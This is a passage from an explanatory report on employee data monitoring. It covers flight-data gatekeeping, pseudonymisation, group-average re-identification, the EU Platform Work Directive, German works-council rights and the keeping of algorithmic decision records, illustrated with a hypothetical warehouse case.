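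A gatekeeper can learn things that the recorder doesn't capture. According to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, a conversation with the pilot may reveal that the event began with a misunderstood radio call. The gatekeeper then discards the identifying data, and nothing goes into the pilot's file. In Marta's warehouse, a gatekeeper could have asked her about the four-hour gap on Wednesday and told the analyst that training hours were distorting the scores, without telling Tom whose hours they were.

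An airline often doesn't need pilots' names to find the cause of a problem. The FAA reports that data combined from many flights has been more useful than detailed data from a single flight for finding the causes of systemic problems. If every type of aircraft descends too fast at one airport, the problem is probably the approach to that airport. If only one type does, the airline would look at that aircraft or at how its pilots train.

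An airline can remove pilots' names and still hold someone accountable for fixing a problem. The British regulator's guidance, the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, requires the safety manager to pass each issue to the manager responsible for the process, who should act within a reasonable time. The airline can therefore ask that manager why the steep descents continue, even if it never learns who flew them. If it hires another company to run the programme, the airline still keeps overall responsibility, as Uganda's regulator, UCAA (2022), points out.

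### What the US rule does and doesn't protect

American airlines join these programmes voluntarily. By 2001, airlines and pilots' associations were threatening to leave unless the FAA promised in a regulation not to use the data against them. The FAA had first proposed to give up only punitive enforcement and keep the right to use the data in "remedial" enforcement. Most commenters objected strongly. The final rule dropped the distinction between punitive and remedial enforcement, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001).

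14 CFR 13.401 prevents the FAA from using data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, "except for criminal or deliberate acts". The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still had this wording in June 2026.

The protection has other limits. It covers only programmes that the FAA has approved, and approval requires the airline to share summary data and have a procedure for correcting problems. The FAA can withdraw approval if the airline ignores a danger that the data reveals. It can also act on evidence from other sources. For example, if the data shows a trend at one airport, an FAA inspector can go there and watch, and the airline has no immunity for what the inspector sees.

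The rule also binds only the regulator. It doesn't mention discipline by the airline, so an American pilot who worries about being fired has to rely on whatever the pilots' union and the airline have agreed. In Britain, the CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* requires the airline's own programme to be "non-punitive". For someone in Marta's position, the British protection matters far more, because it restricts her employer, which can dismiss her.

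### Honest mistakes and reckless conduct

No airline can promise that it will never act against a pilot, whatever the data shows. Aviation uses the idea of a just culture to decide when punishment is acceptable. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), a law on reporting safety incidents, defines this as a culture in which people aren't punished for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts aren't tolerated.

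A newly trained forklift driver who misjudges a turn has made an honest mistake, while an experienced driver who disables the speed limiter to finish early has committed a wilful violation. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as when a driver skips a mirror check that everyone skips on busy nights. Punishing that driver would be unfair and would not change everyone else's habit.

A just culture partly conflicts with anonymity, because nobody can judge whether an action fits someone's training without knowing who did it and how they were trained. To address this, the CAA's guidance has management and crew representatives sign a procedure in advance, which must state when the airline may lift confidentiality because of gross negligence or a "significant continuing safety concern". The second reason doesn't depend on blame. A pilot who tries hard but keeps landing too far down the runway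 still endangers passengers, and the airline has to be able to find and retrain that pilot. After an accident, the recordings become investigation data and may fall outside the agreement.

This arrangement gives the gatekeeper a lot of power. If gatekeepers protect colleagues who should stop flying, people who see only anonymous events may not notice. AOPA calls the American system an honour system and says it works. An employer copying it could add a check by giving each person a code that stays the same for a year. The review team could then see that four serious events were linked to the same code and require the gatekeeper to act, without knowing the person's name.

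### Process logs, office software and driver cameras

In process mining, the employer can replace the user's name in each line of the log with a code and store the list that links codes to names separately. This is called pseudonymisation. Because the employer can reverse it, European law still treats the log as personal data.

The codes that replace users' names are easier to break than they look. If only one person approves invoices above €50,000, anyone who knows that can identify her code and follow her whole working day. If the software generates codes by applying a fixed formula to staff numbers, anyone with the formula and a list of staff numbers can recompute the codes and match them to people. Replacing each user with a team or role is safer and still shows where invoices wait, but it hides how work passes between individuals, which is sometimes the cause of the delay.

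Microsoft widely released Productivity Score, a feature of its office software, in November 2020. It let administrators see on how many of the past 28 days a named employee had used email, chat and other tools. Privacy researchers called this workplace surveillance. On 1 December, Microsoft announced that it would remove the names and show these figures only for the organisation as a whole. It later renamed the feature Adoption Score.

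The change was possible because the stated purpose was to find out whether an organisation uses the software it pays for, which doesn't require names. But the underlying records remained. Microsoft's separate usage reports have hidden users' names by default since September 2021, but an administrator can change that setting. If nobody else in the company has to agree, the protection depends on the administrator being willing to refuse a manager who asks for names.

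Cameras in delivery vans and lorries are the hardest case, because coaching a driver requires knowing who the driver is. A typical system saves a short clip when it detects hard braking or a phone in the driver's hand. A reviewer watches the clip, and a coach discusses it with the driver. Hiding the driver's name achieves little when the face is visible, so the company has to limit who sees the clip, what they may do with it and how long it is kept. A coach who is also the driver's supervisor will find it hard to ignore the clip when deciding on a promotion. The company could instead let the supervisor see only that the coaching took place, with exceptions written down in advance.

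Drivers sometimes want the footage themselves, since it can show that a crash wasn't their fault. A rule that only the company may lift confidentiality would be unfair to them.

| Data | What the usual reader sees | Who can identify a person | Whose approval they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data | Events without the crew's names | The gatekeeper, for a limited time | The gatekeeper's own, within an agreement that both sides signed |
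| Pseudonymised process log | Steps, times and codes | Whoever holds the list of codes, and sometimes anyone who knows the work | Whatever the employer has decided, which may be nobody's |
| Microsoft's score since December 2020 | Figures for the whole organisation | Nobody through the score, though other reports can show names | An administrator's, for the other reports |
| Driver camera | A clip of the driver | Anyone who can open the clip | Often nobody's, once they have access |

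The employer could require two approvals for the process log, one from the compliance officer and one from someone the staff have chosen. In some countries, a works council agreement can make this binding.

### How a group average can reveal one person's figure

Even if a dashboard shows only averages, two of them can be enough to work out one person's result. Suppose it shows that six people completed an average of 40 tasks each, or 240 in total. A manager then filters out one of them, Priya, and the average for the other five is 42, or 210 in total. Priya must have completed 240 − 210 = 30 tasks.

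If *n* people average *A* and the same group without one person averages *B*, that person's figure is *nA* − (*n* − 1)*B*. A manager who knows the group's size and both averages can therefore calculate the figure, even if the software never displays an individual record.

The usual safeguard is a minimum group size. Viva Insights, Microsoft's product for analysing working patterns, withholds results for groups below a minimum, which is normally ten people but which an employer can lower to five. A minimum of five wouldn't protect Priya, because the manager could still see averages for the group of six that includes her and the group of five that doesn't, and work out her figure from the two. A minimum of ten would protect her here, but the same subtraction works on a department of 1,000 if the averages are exact and the manager can filter out one person.

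The employer can protect Priya by preventing managers from comparing results for a group with and without her. It can fix the groups in advance, so that nobody can build a group of everyone except her. Or the software can refuse any request whose group differs from an earlier one by only a few people. The software has to compare requests from different managers too, since two of them could share their results. Fixed groups still reveal a little information when someone leaves, although the other members' figures will usually have changed by the next month.

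Rounding offers limited protection. If the dashboard rounds both averages to the nearest whole number, the manager can still work out that Priya completed about 25 to 35 tasks, which is clearly below the others' average.

The software can also add a random error to each average, large enough to hide any one person's contribution. This is the idea behind differential privacy. If nobody can complete more than 60 tasks, one person can shift the average of a six-person team by up to 10, and an error large enough to hide that would make the figure nearly useless. In a group of 300, one person can shift the average by at most 0.2, so a much smaller error is enough. Random error is therefore a good safeguard for a large company's overall figures but not for a small team's.

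None of these methods protects individuals when everyone in a group has the same result. If a dashboard shows that 100% of a ten-person team missed their individual targets, the manager knows each person's result.

### Do people report more when they expect no punishment?

*Fairly Disciplined* (Rosenkrans, 2009) reports that China's regulator required airlines to install flight data recorders from 1997 but let each airline decide how to use the data. Many used it to punish pilots. Shanghai Airlines tried both punitive and non-punitive approaches. Under the punitive approach, managers called in pilots whose flights had broken a limit, punished them and sent notices naming them to the whole fleet. Crews said as little as possible, and captains became reluctant to let first officers fly because a captain was punished for a first officer's mistake.

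From 2005, the airline stopped punishing pilots for minor and moderate breaches if they reported them within 48 hours, the recorder confirmed their account and they hadn't had a related breach in the previous 12 months. The most serious breaches still led to a 30-day suspension, retraining, a possible fine and a notice with the pilots' names, but not to dismissal. Crews filed 4 reports in 2004, 262 in 2005, 540 in 2006 and 716 in 2007.

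These are the airline's own numbers, provided by the manager who designed the programme. They also overstate how many hidden problems were revealed, since many reports concerned landings that pilots wrongly thought had broken a limit. Pilots also now had a selfish reason to report, because a prompt report could spare them a penalty. Still, a rise from 4 to 716 is hard to explain unless pilots had really changed their expectations of what would happen to them.

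The recorder would have caught the breaches anyway, but the reports quickly added the crew's explanation. Before that, the airline's information had often been two or three weeks old. The rate of breaches did not rise, which is some evidence against the worry that leniency makes people careless. Rosenkrans gives no figures showing that flying became safer.

The middle managers objected most. When the first notice without names went out, a manager in charge of two fleets demanded to know who had made the mistake. He said he wasn't going to do anything if it was a pilot from someone else's fleet. The programme's designer wanted him to look for the same problem among his own pilots, and a name would have given him an excuse not to.

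The evidence from Europe covers far more flights but is harder to interpret. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) reviews the 2014 regulation, which protects people who report incidents. The number of reports entering the EU's central database each year rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. But the regulation also made many organisations set up reporting systems for the first time, so the protection doesn't explain the whole increase. Accidents fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect. The Commission concedes that it couldn't separate the regulation's effect from other influences on safety, and the accident rate had been falling since 2014, before the regulation applied. The evidence that non-punitive schemes increase reporting is fairly good, but the claim that they prevent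 accidents rests mostly on the plausible idea that airlines fix more of the problems they hear about.

### When the promise fails

A promise not to punish can fail if nobody enforces it. China's regulator asked airlines to adopt non-punitive programmes in 2003, but in 2009 one of its officials told Rosenkrans that some still used the data mainly to punish pilots. The European Commission found that 11 EU member states had not designated a body to enforce the just culture rules. It also found that in small organisations, the circumstances of an incident can reveal who was involved even after the name is removed.

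Managers can also get the data through other departments. Maintenance staff, for instance, need flight recordings too, and a promise that covers only the safety department doesn't bind them. Partly for this reason, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has changed its guidance. The *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) recommends that airlines protect crews' identities consistently when they use the data for purposes other than safety. The changes apply from 2027, two years after publication. An employer with a process mining tool has the same weakness if it removes names from the dashboard but leaves them in the order system that supplies its data.

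Even a clear promise to delete data after a set time may not keep it out of court. In June 2023, Germany's Federal Labour Court considered the case of a foundry worker dismissed for allegedly leaving before a shift and still collecting the pay. The foundry had told staff that it kept recordings from its gate camera for 96 hours, but its evidence included footage that it examined much later. The court held that a breach of data protection law doesn't automatically exclude openly recorded footage of deliberate misconduct, and that an agreement with the works council can't exclude it either. The foundry would have had no footage to submit if it had deleted the recording after 96 hours.

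## How can employees and their representatives find out and object?

Rules on who may use workplace data sometimes fail, and then the employee has to contest the result. Suppose Tom never asks Marta about Wednesday and issues the written warning. She knows she spent four hours training a colleague, but to get the warning cancelled she needs five things from the warehouse:

- Notice that software flagged her. Without it, she may assume that Tom simply dislikes her work, and nobody will look at the score.
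- Her data. Without the scan log, she can't show that her record contains a four-hour gap.
- The reasons. If she has the log but not the formula, she can see the gap but not that the software counted it as picking time.
- A human contact. A good explanation achieves nothing in a mailbox that nobody reads.
- Someone who can reverse the outcome. A personnel officer may agree with every word and still have no power to cancel a manager's warning.

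An appeal can also fail because of bad timing. EU data protection law gives an employer a month to answer a request for personal data, and longer in complex cases. If the warehouse allows ten days for appeals, Marta may have to appeal before she has seen the log. It would be fairer to start the ten days when she receives her data, and not to count the warning towards dismissal until someone has decided the appeal.

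### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) contains the most complete set of these rights in EU law. It protects people who get work through digital platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Most of its rules on software apply to the self-employed as well as to employees.

| What the person needs | What the platform must provide |
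|---|---|
| Notice | A written description of the systems that affect them, by the first working day |
| Data | The data their work generates, including ratings, in a form they can take elsewhere |
| Reasons | The main factors the system uses and their relative importance, and an explanation of any decision it took or supported |
| A contact | A named person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the decision |
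| Reversal | A review on request, with a written reply within two weeks |

The platform must give written reasons for the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing payment, by the day they take effect.

A courier's right to an explanation and a review covers decisions "taken or supported" by software, so it applies even when the software only advised a person. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an employer can argue that a manager's involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions.

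Under the directive, only a human may restrict, suspend or end someone's contract or account, or make any other equally harmful decision. The directive doesn't say what this person must read or ask, so a platform could still try to satisfy the rule by having someone quickly click to approve each decision. It does require platforms to have enough staff to oversee the systems, with the authority to override them.

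A platform has two weeks to reply to a request for review, but it must correct a decision that infringed someone's rights within two weeks of making it, so the correction can be due before the reply. A courier who asks for a review 10 days after the decision could get the reply on day 24, ten days after the correction was due. The directive doesn't require the platform to keep the courier's account open in the meantime. If the account is closed, a courier who earns €500 a week would lose €1,000 while waiting two weeks for a reply. If the platform can't correct the mistake, it must offer compensation.

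Wrongful deactivations seem common enough for this to matter. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing (cited in Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). These figures rely on workers' own accounts and come from outside the EU.

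Some faults are hard for one worker to see. Simet and Bacciarelli also describe a 2020 ruling by a Bologna court that Deliveroo's software had unlawfully penalised couriers. Those who missed shifts got less access to later ones, even if they had been ill or on strike. A single courier would have noticed only that good shifts had become scarce. The directive therefore requires platforms to evaluate the effects of individual decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a repeat, such as changing the system or switching it off.

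Two years is a long interval for software that may change every month. Couriers can compare experiences sooner, because platforms must give them a private way to contact each other and must not monitor it.

### Most countries missed the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten others had finished their consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

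The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't published a draft. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had recently asked the federal government for one.

People generally can't sue a private company under a directive that their country hasn't adopted. A courier in Berlin therefore can't yet sue a platform for failing to reply within two weeks, although the GDPR still applies. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026)). It can also take them to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistleblowers,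 but such fines don't go to couriers who have lost their accounts.

Even in Estonia, the directive wouldn't help Marta. To be covered, a business must use automated monitoring or decision-making and provide a service at a distance by electronic means, at a customer's request. Organising individuals' paid work must also be an essential part of that service. Her warehouse uses this kind of automation, but its customers order goods, and it manages its own pickers internally.

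The directive covers only platform workers because legislators wanted to address platforms that often treat people as self-employed while controlling their work. That problem explains why the directive presumes that such people are employees, but it is a poor reason to give a courier an explanation and deny one to a warehouse picker whose employer uses similar software. The European Parliament's 2025 proposal would extend comparable rights to other workers.

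### What a German works council can insist on

German employees with a works council can influence a tool before it flags anyone. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's consent to introduce or use technology designed to monitor behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The consent requirement would therefore cover the warehouse's process mining tool as well as its scanners, provided the log can identify individuals.

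If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The board has an equal number of members from each side and a neutral chair. The council can delay a tool and bargain over its use, but may not be able to block it permanently.

Since 2021, the law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI. The employer pays for the expert and can't argue that the council doesn't need one, but the two sides must still agree on the expert and the fee. The employer must also consult the council before every dismissal, and a dismissal without this consultation is void.

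The campaign group AlgorithmWatch reads the works council's rights very broadly. Its *Positionen zum Einsatz von KI im Personalmanagement* (2020) argues that German employers may not use people analytics without either each employee's consent or a works agreement, a binding contract between employer and council. It adds that a system nobody can explain to the council breaches the council's right to information. If that is correct, the employer is responsible even when the supplier won't disclose how the system works.

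But works councils don't always know enough to use their rights. In slides by the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut (2025), works councils reported that they were unsure how personnel systems worked and what the risks were. They found their role very complex and wondered how to deal with frequent updates. Employees without a works council have none of these collective rights.

### Deutsche Telekom's charter, clause by clause

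The group works council and management at Deutsche Telekom agreed a charter on ethics and AI with nine principles. *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement* (2025), a case study from the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, describes how the charter treats decisions about staff.

The central clause of an agreement covers the purposes for which AI may be used. In personnel matters, AI may only make recommendations, and people alone decide. To prevent managers from approving recommendations without review, the agreement also has to state what they must check.

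Another clause in the Telekom charter bans analysing emotions. This is easier to enforce, because a breach doesn't depend on how carefully anyone works. The council can ask the supplier whether the product has such a feature and insist that the company switch it off. The charter predates the EU's AI Act, which also restricts emotion recognition at work.

Telekom also set up a group of AI experts from both sides, so the works council has people who can follow the technology between negotiations. The councils described in the Sinzheimer slides seemed to lack such people.

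Neither of the two principles settles who can see the data, how an employee gets a decision reviewed, or what happens when the software changes. For Marta's warehouse, an invented agreement could add these clauses:

- Access: Tom may open a picker's scan log only to review a flag. The picker and the works council get a message whenever anyone opens it.
- Review: nobody issues a warning before hearing the picker. If the picker appeals, a manager from another site decides within two weeks, and the warning has no effect until then.
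- Changes: the employer gives four weeks' notice of any change to the formula, the threshold or the recommended action. A new purpose requires a new agreement.

The last clause needs a test for whether a minor update counts as a change, or the council will have to discuss every bug fix. The analyst could run the old and new versions on last month's data. If anyone's score crosses the threshold in either direction, the update counts.

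The agreement should also set out the consequences of a breach. As in the foundry case, a German court may admit evidence even if an agreement with the works council forbids its use. A clause requiring the employer to withdraw any warning based on forbidden data would give Marta a more direct remedy.

### What workers' representatives ask for

*Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and Thalmann, 2025) reports what 12 current and prospective workers' representatives said they would require before accepting AI in personnel management. The researchers, from the University of Graz in Austria, held three workshops between December 2023 and June 2024, each lasting about two hours and attended by seven or eight people.

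In the first workshop, participants learned about AI. In the second, they said which uses worried them and what they would require. The researchers then searched the literature for measures that could meet these requirements and sorted the measures into three levels of strictness. In the third workshop, participants ranked the requirements and chose the measures they thought most suitable.

Choosing applicants worried them most, followed by analysing staff and predicting who will leave, then training and development. They ranked organisational and technical requirements separately:

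| Requirement | Rank | Measure they preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Control over accuracy | Organisational, 1st | Continuous monitoring while the system is in use |
| Human oversight | Organisational, 2nd | People can overrule the system at every step and decide whether to use it at all |
| Clear responsibilities | Organisational, 3rd | Rules on access, with a log of who did what |
| Transparency | Technical, 1st | An explanation of the factors behind a decision |
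| Lawful use | Technical, joint 2nd | Agreements that go beyond the law |
| Data security | Technical, joint 2nd | Certification by an outside body |

Participants didn't always want the strictest option. The researchers offered a complete record of every step in the process as a means of control, but a works council member from warehouse logistics thought that "nobody would look at it". Participants also preferred an access log over active surveillance of everyone who used the system.

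They were much less trusting about compliance. One works council chair wanted outside certification because there was "too much in-house cheating". The chair said their employer already had a works agreement, but they couldn't always monitor it. So even with an agreement, somebody still needs to check what the software does.

Twelve people are too few to show what workers' representatives in general think. A union representative also helped to choose them, five were not active on a works council at the time, and the participants picked from measures the researchers had found. They weren't all hostile to the technology. One thought a computer would probably choose applicants more objectively than a person, if that were possible.

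### Cost, delay and confidentiality

Employers can reasonably object to the cost of outside experts, especially when they have few workers. Suppose an expert charges €1,500 a day and needs four days to examine a system. The €6,000 fee comes to €15 per worker for a warehouse with 400 pickers, but €300 per worker for one with 20. The Platform Work Directive requires a platform to pay for an expert only if it has more than 250 workers in the country, and only if the expenses are proportionate. This spares small platforms the cost, but their workers may have to do without an expert.

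Employers also do not have to draft a works agreement on AI from scratch. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from the digital industry's association, sets out the main elements of such an agreement. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026) provides an annotated template.

Delay is a bigger problem, because a company that negotiates every tool separately may still be discussing one version when the next arrives. To avoid this, the group works council at IBM in Germany sought a framework agreement to simplify talks about the many AI applications it expected (Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, 2022). It already had good experience with a similar agreement on information technology from before 2000. During the wait, an employer can also run a tool without letting its flags count against anyone.

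The employer may have to protect a supplier's trade secrets and the privacy of other staff. To recalculate her score on paper, Marta needs her own log, the formula and the median for that week, but not the source code or her colleagues' names.

A statistical model with hundreds of inputs is harder to check, because a list of the main factors wouldn't let anyone reproduce the result. Houston's teachers had this problem. The solution is to let an independent expert examine the system under a duty of confidentiality. In disputes under the Platform Work Directive, courts must be able to order a platform to disclose confidential evidence, and must have ways to protect that evidence.

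### Records that let someone check the decision

Suppose Marta receives the warning in May and an appeal panel meets in October. The panel has to reconstruct what Tom knew and did, for which it needs five records:

- The output as Tom saw it, including the score of 85 and the recommendation.
- The version of the system. If the analyst removed training hours from the formula in June, running Marta's week again gives about 96, and the panel can't tell why the software ever flagged her.
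- The evidence, meaning a copy of the scan log and anything else Tom consulted.
- Tom's reasons, in his own words and written at the time. A ticked box marked "reviewed" shows only that he ticked it.
- Any override, with the name of the person who made it. The warehouse should keep equally good records when Tom accepts a flag, because otherwise the panel can examine his disagreements with the software but not his approvals.

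The software can save the first three automatically, but only Tom can supply his reasons.

The warehouse should also keep its logs for at least as long as a warning stays on file, plus the time for an appeal. Marta's warning stays on her file for a year, but the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months. If she gets a second warning in month eleven and faces dismissal, the evidence behind the first may be gone.

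### When records become another way to monitor staff

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Accountability Capture* that when organisations keep records like these to make algorithms accountable, people adapt their work to fit the records. They extend Philip Agre's 1993 argument that computers can track work only after someone has divided it into units that a computer can register, and that people then adapt their work to those units.

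They divide the process into five phases. At the warehouse, the company might study how managers review flags (analysis) and decide that a review consists of opening the log, asking the picker and writing a reason (articulation). It would then tell managers to work this way (imposition) and add a form that records each step and its time (instrumentation). Later, someone might analyse the forms and find another use for them (elaboration), such as ranking managers by how many flags they clear in an hour. Tom would then have a reason to skip the call to the shift supervisor, which takes ten minutes and isn't recorded on the form.

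Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who worked with or managed algorithmic systems in 21 countries. Of these, 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 58% said keeping records had changed the organisation. Most of those who reported changes thought they were positive, and some said staff had become more careful.

Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, but only 18% considered the possible reuse of data a concern. Twenty-three respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people changing large amounts of information to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit. Another mentioned an "Orwellian feeling", and some said colleagues had become depressed or less focused.

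The survey can't show how common these effects are in personnel work. The researchers recruited respondents online, most had no more than five years' experience, and their systems ranged from hiring to logistics. "Monitor or improve" also covers harmless uses, such as finding out who needs training. Still, the survey is useful evidence that records collected to check a system can be used to check its users, and that people may respond by making the records less truthful.

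Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations restrict the use of such records for surveillance and regularly check that the recorded categories still describe the work. The warehouse could keep the five records the panel needs and leave out keystrokes and the minutes Tom spends on each screen. It would then have one less way to spot approvals made in fifteen seconds, but it could still find careless managers by planting test cases.

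Reviewers may also need protection from their own employer. The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise people for overseeing their systems, which includes overriding automated decisions. The directive doesn't cover an ordinary warehouse manager like Tom, so a works agreement would have to protect him from being penalised if his records show that he discards more flags than his director would like.
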